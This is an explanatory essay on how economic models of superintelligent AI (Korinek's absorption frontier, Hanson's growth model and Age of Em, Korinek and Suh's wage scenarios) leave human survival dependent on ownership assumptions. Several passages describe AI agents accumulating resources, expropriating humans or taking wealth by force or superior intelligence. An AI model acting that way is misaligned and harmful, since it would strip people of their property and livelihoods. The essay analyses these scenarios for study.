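# Limits of economic models for predicting what happens to humanity as superintelligent AI systems evolve

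## What an economic model explains and what it takes as given

Economists study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with their usual small mathematical models, in which workers, firms and machines produce, trade and save. In some of these models, AI systems can do all the work that people now do. The equations give a growth rate, a path for wages and a stock of machines, but they often don't determine whether the humans in such an economy live well, live badly or die out.

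An economy that grows many times faster than today's ought to be able to feed everyone in it, yet an economic model can predict that growth rate and leave open whether humans survive. This is because of how economists build models, particularly what they assume rather than derive.

### The parts of a model

A model starts with agents, the people or firms that make choices. Each agent has preferences (a ranking of the things it might end up with) and an endowment (what it owns at the start, such as labour, land, capital or computing hardware). Technology is the set of available ways to turn inputs into outputs. Property rights determine who may use or sell what. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent wants to change its behaviour, given the situation it faces. Most of the theory concerns competitive, or Walrasian, equilibrium, in which prices equate supply and demand in every market and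 no buyer or seller is big enough to influence those prices.

The economist specifies the agents, preferences, endowments, technology and property rights in advance, and the model determines prices and consumption. A small example shows how much the results depend on these inputs. Ada and Ben live in an economy with ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine. Each values a bundle at the square root of loaves times bottles, so both prefer a balance of the two goods. In equilibrium, one loaf trades for one bottle. If Ben starts with *b* loaves and *v* bottles, he ends with (*b* + *v*)/2 of each, and Ada has the rest.

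The price is the same whatever *b* and *v* are, but what Ben ends up with depends only on *b* and *v*. If Ada starts with all the bread and Ben with all the wine, each ends up with five units of bread and five of wine. If Ada starts with everything, Ben ends up with nothing, though the price and the total are the same. Knowing their tastes isn't enough to tell which case is real, so someone has to find out who owns what at the start.

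What counts as given also varies from model to model, and population is the case that matters most here. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sets out the standard equations for two past eras. For the world before industry, economists write

Y = A · F(T, L)

where output Y depends on technology A, land T and labour L. Population is a result in this model: people multiply until one more worker produces just enough to keep one more worker alive. For the industrial age the equation becomes Y = A · F(K, L), with capital K in place of land, and labour now grows so slowly that economists usually take its path as given. Over a few decades of ordinary growth that shortcut does little harm. In a model of an AI economy, it means that the number of humans follows a path the economist typed in, and such a model cannot produce extinction however low wages fall.

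### Efficient outcomes and who survives them

Economists' usual minimum standard for an outcome is Pareto efficiency, which means that no reallocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Two theorems connect this standard to markets.

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that there is a market for everything people care about and nobody's actions help or harm others outside those markets. The proof supposes that there is a rearrangement that some people like better and nobody likes less. Those who like it better could not have afforded their new bundles, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least as much as the old one, assuming that people always want a little more of something. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than everything in the economy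 is worth, so the economy cannot supply them.

Conversely, by the second welfare theorem, any Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some distribution of starting endowments, given some further technical conditions.

Giving Ada everything and Ben nothing is Pareto efficient, since any loaf for Ben has to come from Ada. The even split and every balanced division in between are also efficient. The first welfare theorem rules out waste but does not select among these outcomes. Under the second theorem's assumptions, a competitive market can reach any of them, given the right starting endowments.

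A market can be in equilibrium even if Ben starves. Standard theory rules this out by assuming that everybody could stay alive without trading at all, as Coles and Hammond (1993) point out in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*. Since trade is voluntary and cannot leave anyone worse off than no trade, everybody survives with it too. Universal survival can therefore look like a finding of the theory when it follows from this assumption. Tjalling Koopmans suggested in 1957 that economists might drop the assumption and let those with too few resources starve. Coles and Hammond found that nobody had followed this up systematically, and did so.

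The main example is a population of farmers who differ only in how much land they own. In an illustrative case, one plot of land and one unit of labour together yield one unit of food. Each farmer can supply four units of labour and needs one unit of food to live. There are 100 farmers and 200 plots, so the land can feed everybody twice over. But 25 farmers own eight plots each, and the other 75 own none.

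If all 100 lived, they would offer 400 units of labour to land that can use only 200. The wage would drop to zero and the landless could not eat, so no equilibrium exists in which everyone survives. In the equilibrium that does exist, a landless farmer's full labour buys exactly one unit of food, and only 50 people find work. The other 50, all landless, starve. (Which of the landless get the jobs is arbitrary.) Coles and Hammond also work out what happens if the government taxes land rents and pays everyone the same amount. With these numbers, a tax of one half is enough:

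| | No transfers | Half of all land rent taxed and shared out equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food produced | 200 | 200 |
| Each landowner's food | 7 | 5 |
| Landless farmers who survive | 25 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| Pareto efficient? | Yes | Yes |

The outcome with 50 deaths is efficient because every plot is already in use. One more worker would grow no extra food, so feeding a starving farmer would mean taking food from someone else. Coles and Hammond also prove that both welfare theorems, with some modifications, hold in large economies where part of the population dies. In their model, markets work perfectly and people starve because of who owns the land. They were arguing against the belief that starvation must be a sign of market failure.

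Economic models also take property rights as given. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that voluntary trade presumes property, contract and agency law, all of which humans built for humans. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, note that the standard model of an exchange economy assumes perfect, costless enforcement and does not explain how agents acquired their endowments. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, replaced the list of endowments with a ranking of strength, under which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds. An equilibrium still exists, and under standard assumptions about preferences it is still Pareto efficient. Weaker agents keep something only because the model limits how much each agent can consume; without that limit, the strongest agent takes everything. A proof that an AI economy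 would be efficient would therefore not show that its members trade rather than take from each other by force.

### Superintelligence, tools and agents

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, that outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek defines as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. No present system is superintelligent, and *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) still treats even an economy transformed by AGI as a case to prepare theory for. But systems that act on their own already exist. Hadfield and Koh cite OpenAI's Codex, released in May 2025, which carries out multi-step software engineering. They also report that OpenAI's five-stage scale puts agents at stage three and AI able to run a whole organisation at stage five.

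In an economic model, an AI system's capability may matter less than whether the economist treats it as a tool or as an agent. A tool is part of the technology. Like a better tractor, it raises output, and its owner collects the return. An AI agent pursues goals by its own actions, so the model must give it preferences and perhaps an endowment of its own. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this distinction in a model of firms where less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass exceptional problems up to more knowledgeable ones. In their model, computing power becomes either AI that can work autonomously, as a co-worker or as a solver of exceptional problems, or AI that cannot.

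Perrier, who is revising the first welfare theorem for economies with AI, uses a finer classification with four categories. A tool does what technology and its assignment dictate. A delegate makes choices on someone else's behalf, under an objective that may differ from that person's good. Agents and welfare subjects are AI systems whose own good counts when economists compare outcomes. This is a stronger use of "agent" than the usual one, which allows that an AI agent may be powerful, rich and active without its own good counting. Perrier himself distinguishes the capacity to decide from welfare status.

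An economist who models AI as an agent rather than as part of the technology has to specify its preferences. Rough guesses about preferences are usually good enough for humans, who need food and dislike dying. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents are optimisers, but that nobody can be sure what they are optimising, because developers cannot specify a complete objective any more than two firms can write a complete contract. Some of the experiments they review find that language models choose as though they were maximising a consistent utility function, while others cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all. Either way, an economist who specifies preferences for an AI agent is making an assumption about how well its training worked.

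### Predictions, forecasts and judgements

Claims about AI and the economy come in three kinds that are easily confused. One is the conditional prediction, which states what would follow from an assumption without claiming that the assumption will hold. Korinek's scenarios are of this kind. He explicitly takes as given that AGI will arrive and that robots able to do any physical work will follow soon afterwards. In his baseline scenario, the tasks humans do have a maximum complexity, which machines reach within 20 years. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, and the economy settles into growth of 18 per cent a year. If task complexity instead has no upper limit, the same framework can produce growth of about 2 per cent a year, with wages rising indefinitely.

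An unconditional forecast is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made one in 2023 when he put AGI 5 to 20 years away, adding that he had little confidence in the figure. To get from a conditional prediction to a forecast, one needs probabilities for the conditions:

P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) + P(B given not A) · P(not A)

An economic model can help estimate conditional probabilities of an outcome B, such as P(B given A). It usually can't help estimate P(A), the probability that the assumption A holds. When A includes "the AI systems respect human property", P(A) is the main thing people want to know.

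A judgement of welfare is a third kind of claim, that an outcome is good or bad for someone whose welfare matters. Amartya Sen, whom Coles and Hammond quote, observed that a society can be Pareto optimal while some of its members live in misery beside the rich. Calling that society bad requires a standard beyond efficiency. Korinek makes a judgement of welfare when he recommends giving a small share of the new output to workers whose wages have collapsed. His growth model shows that this would be affordable, but not that anyone would do it, and he warns that the politics may be difficult. Someone who reads "18 per cent growth" and concludes that people will be rich is making all three kinds of claim at once.

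### Closing assumptions

A closing assumption is an assumption added from outside a model to determine a quantity that the model's equations leave open. In the bread and wine economy, one closing assumption is a statement of what Ben owned at the start, which determines what he eats.

One could object that this is true of every model and every result. A growth rate needs inputs too, such as a rate of technical progress, so why single out the fate of humans? The trouble is that it needs *additional* inputs, and they can vary a great deal while the total stays put. The farmers grow 200 units of food whether 50 of them die or none. For the age of AGI, Korinek writes

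Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines, meaning AI computing power and robots, that can replace human labour one for one. Output depends only on the sum L + M. Ten units of human labour with ninety of machine labour give the same Y as no human labour with a hundred of machine labour. In the industrial-age equation the loss of the workers would have shown up as a loss of output, so a prediction of high output told an economist something about the workers. Here it tells her nothing about them. Korinek had reached a related point in earlier slides, Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, where humans and machines both use up resources to maintain themselves. The steady states of that economy form a whole frontier of possible human and machine populations.

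The separation is not always complete. Who owns what can affect how much people save and how hard they work, and therefore the growth rate. If some human work turned out to be irreplaceable, output would again depend on human survival. But for economies in which machines can do everything, the thesis to test is that a model can determine the path of the whole economy without determining what happens to the humans in it, and that economists can derive the latter only by adding closing assumptions about who owns what, whether anyone respects that ownership, what the AI systems want, and whose welfare counts.

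## How economics describes a society of AI agents

In the equation for the age of AGI, machines are a quantity M that somebody builds and owns. To describe a society of AI agents, an economist also has to specify how the agents get resources, what they use them for and how fast they multiply. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, did this by rewriting the basic model of an economy so that humans and machines enter it on the same terms. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built a growth model in which intelligent machines multiply like a population, and later wrote a book about a society of copied human minds. Both economists derive a good deal about the machines, but their conclusions about humans rely on an assumption about ownership.

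### Humans and machines as one kind of entity

Textbook economics separates the two at every step. Humans are agents: they consume, supply labour, act on their preferences and increase in number at some given rate. Machines are objects: their owners invest in them, they supply capital services, technology determines what they do, and their stock follows an equation of its own. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, put the two lists side by side and merged them. In his framework humans and machines are both "entities", and every entity does four things:

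1. It absorbs resources, an amount *x* per period, to maintain itself, improve itself or multiply.
2. It supplies services to production, such as human labour or machine labour.
3. It behaves in a way that an economist can describe as if it had preferences.
4. Its numbers follow a law of motion, N′ = G(x) · N, where N is this period's population, N′ is the next period's, and the growth factor G depends on how much each entity absorbs.

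Absorption covers what economists usually call consumption for humans and investment for machines. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, and he considers the economic function the same. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) applied the idea to the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018. Of a GDP of $20.4 trillion a year, Korinek counted $13.9 trillion of consumption as human absorption, $3.6 trillion of investment as machine absorption and $3.5 trillion of government spending as shared. (The parts exceed the total because the United States imports more than it exports.) He thinks the machine figure is much too low, because firms book most machine absorption as running costs. But investment also includes new houses, which serve humans, so the split has errors in both directions.

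The third property is easy to meet. Korinek notes that an entity can absorb resources without being conscious. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), which presents an earlier version of the framework, treats maximising a utility function and maximising the growth factor G as equivalent descriptions of the same behaviour, so it can model an AI agent without specifying what the agent values.

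This description depends on the assumption that AI agents spend what they get on themselves and on making more of their kind. Korinek supports it with a claim he takes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find it useful to preserve itself, improve itself and accumulate resources, whatever its final goal. But a system that accumulates resources won't necessarily spend them on copies of itself. It might want them for proving theorems or looking after people.

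The law of motion covers several older models as special cases. For ordinary capital it is N′ = (1 − δ)N + X, so next year's machines are this year's, less the fraction δ that wears out, plus new investment X. For humans in a poor society Korinek writes

N′ = min(1, x/s) · (1 + n) · N

where s is subsistence income and n is the rate at which a well-fed population grows. If each person gets at least s, the population grows at rate n. If each gets half of s, the next generation is roughly half as large. A model with this equation can produce extinction.

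Korinek also applies the framework to large technology companies. He treats them as early examples of artificially intelligent agents because they absorb large sums to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have little control over them. He also considers rich humans who enhance their bodies and minds until they are, economically, a separate type of entity. Ordinary people would compete with these humans for resources much as they would with machines.

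Production uses both kinds of labour and a factor T in fixed supply, such as land or energy:

Y = F(a · H, b · M, T)

Here H and M are the numbers of humans and machines, and *a* and *b* are their productivities. Markets clear when the two groups together absorb exactly what the economy produces. The fixed factor makes them compete, because each extra machine adds less than the one before, and land covered with solar panels can't be used to grow wheat. Without the fixed factor, machines could build more machines and power stations indefinitely, and human absorption would never have to fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise identifies land and energy as the probable long-run limits on human wages, but cautions that wages are not the same as welfare.

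### Horses and tractors

Korinek's simplest pair of entities is humans and horses, which lived together for centuries until tractors made horses useless on farms. He takes the comparison from the economist Wassily Leontief, who expected humans to lose their place as the most important factor of production just as horses had lost theirs (*The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, 1983).

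*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, by Tim H, an economist who posts on the forum LessWrong, describes how horses did well under new technology until the internal combustion engine. Canals did not reduce the total demand for horses, even though a horse towing a barge could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in three years. But goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Unlike canals and railways, the internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. By 1960 the US horse population was 85 per cent below its peak.

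Some economists argue that comparative advantage will always leave humans something useful to do. Tim H uses an example to show why it didn't keep horses in work. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. By comparative advantage, someone with one of each and three acres to plough should have the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the owner is better off without the horse. In Korinek's terms, what the horse adds to output has fallen below its subsistence.

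The analogy with horses has weak points. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, so upkeep fell too, and AI might lower the cost of human necessities much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping horses. A bigger difference is that horses owned nothing, whereas people with land or other assets could live off the income even if their labour lost its value.

Horses' owners also controlled how the horse population changed over time. In 1940, only 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from US farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Presumably many of the others died and nobody bred replacements. Humans have so far decided on their own numbers, and we can't tell from the horse analogy whether that will continue.

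### The absorption frontier

A steady state is a situation in which both populations hold constant, so that each human absorbs exactly the subsistence income s and each machine exactly its upkeep u. Since the two groups absorb everything the economy produces,

s · H + u · M = Y

Many pairs of H and M satisfy this equation. Korinek calls the set of possible steady states the absorption frontier. The human maximum, at one end, is the largest human population the economy can support. The machine maximum, at the other end, has the most machines and, if machines can do all the work, no humans.

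Korinek works out the ends for a case in which human and machine labour simply add up:

Y = T^α · (a · H + b · M)^(1−α)

If machines are bad enough, the human maximum contains no machines at all, because each one would take more from humans in upkeep than it added to output. The condition for this is

(1 − α) · b/u < a/s

The left side has the extra factor (1 − α) because a machine is worth having only if its *marginal* product covers its upkeep, whereas humans who own the land live on the whole of output, including the rent. If α is one half, a machine has to do twice as much work per unit of upkeep as a human before humans gain from having any machines. Above that threshold, machines support additional humans, and Korinek calls them symbiotic. The human maximum then includes machines as well as more people than a human-only economy could support.

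But symbiosis at the human maximum doesn't mean the economy ends up there. Korinek writes, "Position on absorption frontier = command over resources." This is an early form of the thesis that a model can determine an economy's possibilities without determining what humans get. He lists several routes to command over resources, none of which follows from the equation for the frontier. Within a system of property rights, AI agents might start with an endowment, or accumulate wealth by being more productive or more patient than humans. Outside such a system, they might extract wealth through superior intelligence or take it by force, as a computer virus takes over processing time without paying.

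Korinek also interprets the two ends in terms of ownership. At the human maximum, each machine gets only its marginal product, which just covers its upkeep, while humans get their own marginal product and all the rent on land. One can read this equally well as an economy in which humans own the machines or as one in which the machines are, as he puts it, "emancipated but broke", since the quantities are the same. Freeing the machines makes no difference to humans in this steady state as long as the machines own no land. At the machine maximum the positions are reversed, and between the two ends humans and machines share the land.

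### An economy without humans

According to Korinek, the machine maximum does not require human customers. He rejects as a fallacy the common objection that factories would stand idle without them. Machines that spend their income on electricity, chips and repairs are customers themselves. The market-clearing equation holds even when machine absorption is the only spending, so if there are no humans, machines absorb all of Y.

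This shows that a machine-only economy is consistent if machines can do every necessary job. If some step in making chips or running power stations required a human, output without humans would be zero, and the machine maximum would have to include some people. The argument therefore removes one reason for thinking humans are indispensable, the need for their spending. Whether their labour is needed depends on the production function the economist chooses.

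An economy's growth rate depends on whose purchases one measures. Korinek expects the things that machines buy to get cheaper faster than the things that humans buy, since human goods contain more human labour. The same economy therefore grows faster when its output is deflated by the prices of what machines buy, and a very high growth rate could consist largely of cheaper computing. He estimated, according to the Darden School of Business, that the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the preceding decade while the human side almost stagnated. Those rates depend on which firms and purchases one assigns to the machines, but the point about prices would hold however one divided them.

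### Land and machines: an illustration

This example uses Korinek's model with invented numbers, setting α to one half and treating human labour as worth nothing. Output is the square root of the product of land and machines, and there are 100 units of land. Each machine uses 0.25 units of output per period to keep running. There are 50 people, and each needs one unit of output to live.

With 100 machines, output is 100, and one more machine would add about 0.5. That is twice its upkeep of 0.25, so building it is profitable. The marginal product of a machine is 5/√M, which falls as machines are added and equals the upkeep at 400 machines, when building more stops being profitable. Output is then √(100 × 400) = 200, of which 100 goes to the machines' upkeep and 100 to landowners as rent.

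There are 400 machines and output is 200 whoever owns the land, but ownership determines what the 50 people get. If they own all the land, each gets 2. If they own 40 per cent of it in equal shares, each gets 0.8, which is too little to live on, though some would survive if the shares were unequal enough. If they own none, they get nothing.

The totals stay the same only as long as AI systems that own land spend their rent on something other than copies of themselves. Suppose instead that AI systems own all the land and spend all the rent on copies. They keep adding machines even after an extra machine adds less to output than its upkeep, because the rent covers the difference. The population stops growing when upkeep takes all output, 0.25M = 10√M, which gives 1,600 machines and an output of 400. This economy is twice as large as the first by the usual measure, total output, but humans receive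 none of it.

When people and AIs each own part of the land, people can be better off if the AI owners multiply. If people again own 40 per cent of the land and the AI owners spend their 60 per cent of the rent on copies of themselves, the number of machines settles at 1,024 and output at 320. More machines on the same land make the land more valuable, so total rent rises from 100 to 160 and the people's share of it from 40 to 64. Each person now gets 1.28, which is enough to survive.

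| Land owned by people | AI owners spend their rent on | Machines | Output | Income per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | (no AI owners) | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| 40% | other things | 400 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 0% | other things | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| 40% | copies | 1,024 | 320 | 1.28 |
| 0% | copies | 1,600 | 400 | 0 |

People need about 29 per cent of the land to survive if the AI landowners spend on copies of themselves, and half if they spend on other things. The exact figures depend on the square root, and the result requires people to keep their land while the machines multiply. In this example, whether people with 40 per cent of the land survive depends on the AI systems' preferences, which Korinek's equivalence between utility and growth allowed him to leave aside.

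Output is also a poor guide to how much there is to share. With 400 machines, the surplus after upkeep is 100 units, the largest this land can yield. That surplus could keep 100 people alive at subsistence, so 400 machines and 100 people is the human maximum on Korinek's frontier. At the machine maximum of 1,600, nothing is left over. Yet national accountants who recorded machine upkeep as investment or as the machines' own consumption would report that the economy had doubled as the number of machines rose from 400 to 1,600.

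Under what Korinek calls the iron law of population, human numbers and the marginal product of human labour fall towards zero if machine productivity keeps rising. This does not happen if humans remain at the human maximum (where AI agents have no property rights), if the scarce factors that go into human goods have no value to AI agents, or if human labour is essential to something AI agents need.

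The first exception seems stricter than it needs to be for humans to survive. In the example, people who securely own half the land survive no matter who owns the rest, and better machines would only raise the rent they collect. The iron law therefore seems to depend on AI agents acquiring nearly everything once they can own anything. Their greater productivity and patience are reasons to expect this, but these are assumptions about saving and the security of property, separate from the frontier. Korinek's policy proposals, which include a subsistence income and property reserved for humans, are also ways of changing who controls the scarce factor.

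Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model an economy in which a single AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Humans own nothing and consume only what a government raises by taxing the AI entity. In one numerical example, capital would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax. The best tax rate for humans, about 11 per cent, would reduce growth to roughly 7 per cent. The economy therefore grows fastest when humans have no income. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can tax an entity that owns everything, and human survival in the model depends on that power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly describes AI agents diverting resources from human consumption while measured GDP rises.

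### Hanson's growth model

Korinek's frontier describes economies that have stopped growing. Hanson had earlier asked how fast an economy would grow on the way, while computers were still getting cheaper. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, starts from a standard production equation. With the letters changed to match those above, it is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · C^γ

where A is general technology, L is labour, C is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. He then makes one change. Labour becomes L = H + M, the sum of human labour and the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. The price of computers falls steadily, and investors put their money wherever it earns most.

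At first, intelligent machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. Ordinary computers complement human workers, so as computers become more plentiful, each worker produces more and wages rise in step with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors start building intelligent machines too, and continue until an intelligent machine earns the same as an ordinary computer. From then on, the wage for a unit of labour, human or machine, equals the yearly cost of holding a computer, which is interest plus the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. If computer prices halve every two years, the wage also halves every two years.

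The number of machines therefore grows until an additional machine earns only enough to cover its cost. Hanson's equations count only the cost of hardware, leaving out wear and running expenses. Korinek's upkeep plays the same role in a steady state. Hanson calls the result Malthusian because the population of intelligent machines grows much faster than output, so income per machine falls.

In a second version of the model, computers shift gradually from complementing human workers to replacing them. Jobs are ranked by how large an advantage humans have over computers, and a moving border separates the jobs that computers do from those that humans do. When a computer takes over a job, it still raises the value of the jobs that humans keep. But the border can move quickly. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, computer prices halve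 every two years, and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year. Computers then go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

The growth rate depends on three things, which are the growth of general technology *g*, the growth of the human population *h* and the rate *p* at which computer prices fall. Before intelligent machines arrive it is

(g + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

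and afterwards

(g + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growing by 1 per cent a year, population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes *p* about 0.347. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year and the second 45 per cent. Most of the difference comes from labour, which grows only as fast as the human population in the first formula but as fast as factories can make computers in the second.

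The human population growth rate *h* appears in the first formula but not in the second. After the transition, the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year whether humans multiplied, dwindled or disappeared, provided that somebody went on investing on the same terms. Hanson writes that human consumption can rise rapidly "if humans own a fixed fraction of capital". Under that assumption, human income grows at the rate of the whole economy while wages collapse, but nothing else in the model keeps the fraction from shrinking to zero.

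A reader of an early version asked Hanson whether his results would change if the machines owned themselves and kept their wages. Hanson (1998) replied in an email that he had not assumed slavery and that his results were the same with or without it. This is right for growth and wages, because an investor can recover the cost of a machine either as its owner or as its creditor. But the outcome for humans is the same only while they are the investors.

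The model makes a conditional prediction, and the 45 per cent follows from the chosen values. Hanson also mentioned an earlier extrapolation he had made from the history of world growth, which put the median date for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years at around 2025. He considered that date very uncertain, and in 2026 the economy is growing far more slowly than that. This counts against the extrapolation but leaves the model untested, since machines have not yet taken over most jobs.

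### "The Age of Em"

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies the same economics to one kind of machine intelligence. An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a specific person's brain, accurate enough to have that person's memories and habits. Anyone with the hardware can copy an em, so one well-trained worker can become a million. Hanson assumes cheap ems and competitive markets with little regulation, and works out the consequences using standard results from economics, physics and other sciences.

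His account of em life is very detailed, with chapters on law, war, status, sexuality, religion and swearing. Once about a thousand scanned humans compete for work, nearly all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware. Ems live in a few hot, dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed and works most of its waking hours. All the copies of one original person form a clan, which raises money, bears liability and negotiates wages for its members. Most work falls to copies who exist for a few hours, finish a task and then end or retire.

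Hanson says the book "mostly ignores humans". It has them retire comfortably, far from the em cities, on the returns from their investments. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that humans are collectively rich and quickly get richer, and that the ems leave them the rest of the Earth, "at least for a while". But he estimates that the whole em era lasts only a year or two by a human calendar, so a human retiree would see its end and whatever followed. He also notes that instabilities in em civilisation limit the expected lifespan of humans, as they do for retired ems who run slowly.

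The imbalance is partly a matter of interest, but the economics of ems and humans also differs. Competition and free copying keep em wages within a fairly narrow range, whoever owns the hardware, but nothing comparable constrains human income. Hanson derives it from the premise that ordinary humans originally owned everything from which the em economy grew, and the condition that they keep a good part of it. He argues that ems might be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate humans because they may depend on the same legal, financial and political systems, and may retain many social ties to humans. He points out that people today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten institutions on which everyone relies. He calls the human retirement a reasonable hope.

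The economist Bryan Caplan attacked this argument in a review on Econlib (2016). He thought that a book without a settled view about the status of ems would have given half its pages to biological humans. He also argued that if humans kept their wealth, they would be no more marginal than rich shareholders are today, even if ems did all the work. His main worry was that ems experience millennia in one human year, so even a small chance of expropriation in each em generation adds up. He estimated that a 0.5 per cent chance per generation would mean a chance of about 40 per cent per human year.

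That figure requires about 100 em generations in a year. If a thousand subjective years pass and a generation lasts 25, there are 40 generations and the chance is 18 per cent, which is still alarming for retired humans to face in one year. The assumption of a constant risk is more doubtful. Hanson's reasons concern dependence on shared institutions. If that dependence lasted, the risk might stay close to zero for a very long time, but if ems built their own institutions, it could rise well above 0.5 per cent. Caplan himself didn't believe in the bloody outcome, because he expected people to choose docile ems to copy. In *What the Future Holds*, he and Hanson agree almost completely that the few remaining humans could live well while vast numbers of machines earn only enough to subsist.

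The agreement does not make the probability of expropriation any less uncertain. For humans to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their property over 100 em generations, the risk of expropriation must be about one in a thousand per generation. Em wages would be near subsistence whether the risk was a tenth of that or a hundred times as large.

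## What humans would live on: wages and ownership

If nobody ever seizes humans' property, and courts and contracts keep working as they do now, humans could live on wages, income from what they own, or transfers from a government or other people. Economists can work out a good deal about wages, because wages depend mainly on technology and on how scarce workers and machines are.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of a copy

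The classic reason for expecting humans to keep earning is comparative advantage, a principle from David Ricardo's theory of trade. It concerns opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up to make one more unit of something. If two producers have different opportunity costs, they can make more in total when each shifts towards the good it can make at a lower opportunity cost than the other, and both gain from trading within a range of prices. This holds even if one of them is better at making everything.

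Suppose that in an hour an AI agent can check 100 contracts or answer 50 letters, and a person can check one contract or answer two letters. In the time each takes to answer a letter, the AI agent could check two contracts but the person could check only half of one, so the person should answer letters. If the person trades each answered letter for one checked contract, an hour's work gets them two contracts checked instead of one. The AI agent's owner gets two letters answered in exchange for two contract checks, when the agent would have needed the time of four checks to answer them itself. Both are better off at any rate between half a contract and two contracts per letter.

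As with the horse and the tractor, none of this determines whether the person can live on what they earn. An hour of their time is worth at most four contracts, or 4 per cent of what the AI agent produces in an hour. In the argument, each producer's time is also fixed. That is fair for two countries or two people, but anyone who needs more AI work can start another copy. The opportunity cost of an AI agent's time is then the cost of running one more copy.

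In the example, a copy takes one twenty-fifth of an hour to answer the two letters a person answers in an hour. If an hour of AI time costs 25 cents, the copy does this work for one cent, and no employer will pay the person more than one cent an hour. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI time costs 1,250 dollars, the same work costs 50 dollars, and the person's hourly wage can reach that amount. Comparative advantage holds in both cases, but the wage depends on the price of computing power and how much of it the work requires. Without these figures, an economist can't say whether wages will cover food and rent.

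When the wage ceiling is this low, small frictions matter too. If handing work to a person and checking it costs an employer two cents an hour, nobody will hire at one cent, and the wage is effectively zero. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the comparison between humans facing an AGI and ants facing humans. Some people argue that the AGI would still gain from trade because its own time has an opportunity cost. If the AGI is willing to trade rather than take what it wants, this is a reason to expect some trade, possibly at a tiny price.

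### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek's scenario of 18 per cent growth and collapsing wages comes from a model he built with Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs for each task. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others.

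Automating a task affects wages in two ways. Firms can spread plentiful capital over more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The gain in output has the larger effect at first and the crowding has the larger effect later, so wages rise and then fall.

Labour stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. Some workers then have to do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before that share reaches 91 per cent, even though there are still tasks that only humans can do.

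Saving can delay or prevent the collapse in wages, because labour stays scarce if capital accumulates fast enough. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, wages still collapse if the share of tasks too difficult for machines shrinks faster than that. If the share shrinks by 9 per cent a year, wages grow by 18 per cent a year, the fastest rate possible in the model. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year as capital catches up. But if there is a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

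The parameter values imply a wage of about 1.40 at the start and 0.5 after full automation, a fall of nearly two thirds. In this model, 0.5 is also what a worker would earn in an economy without machines. Workers in an industrial economy earn more than that because using capital requires their labor, which is no longer true after full automation.

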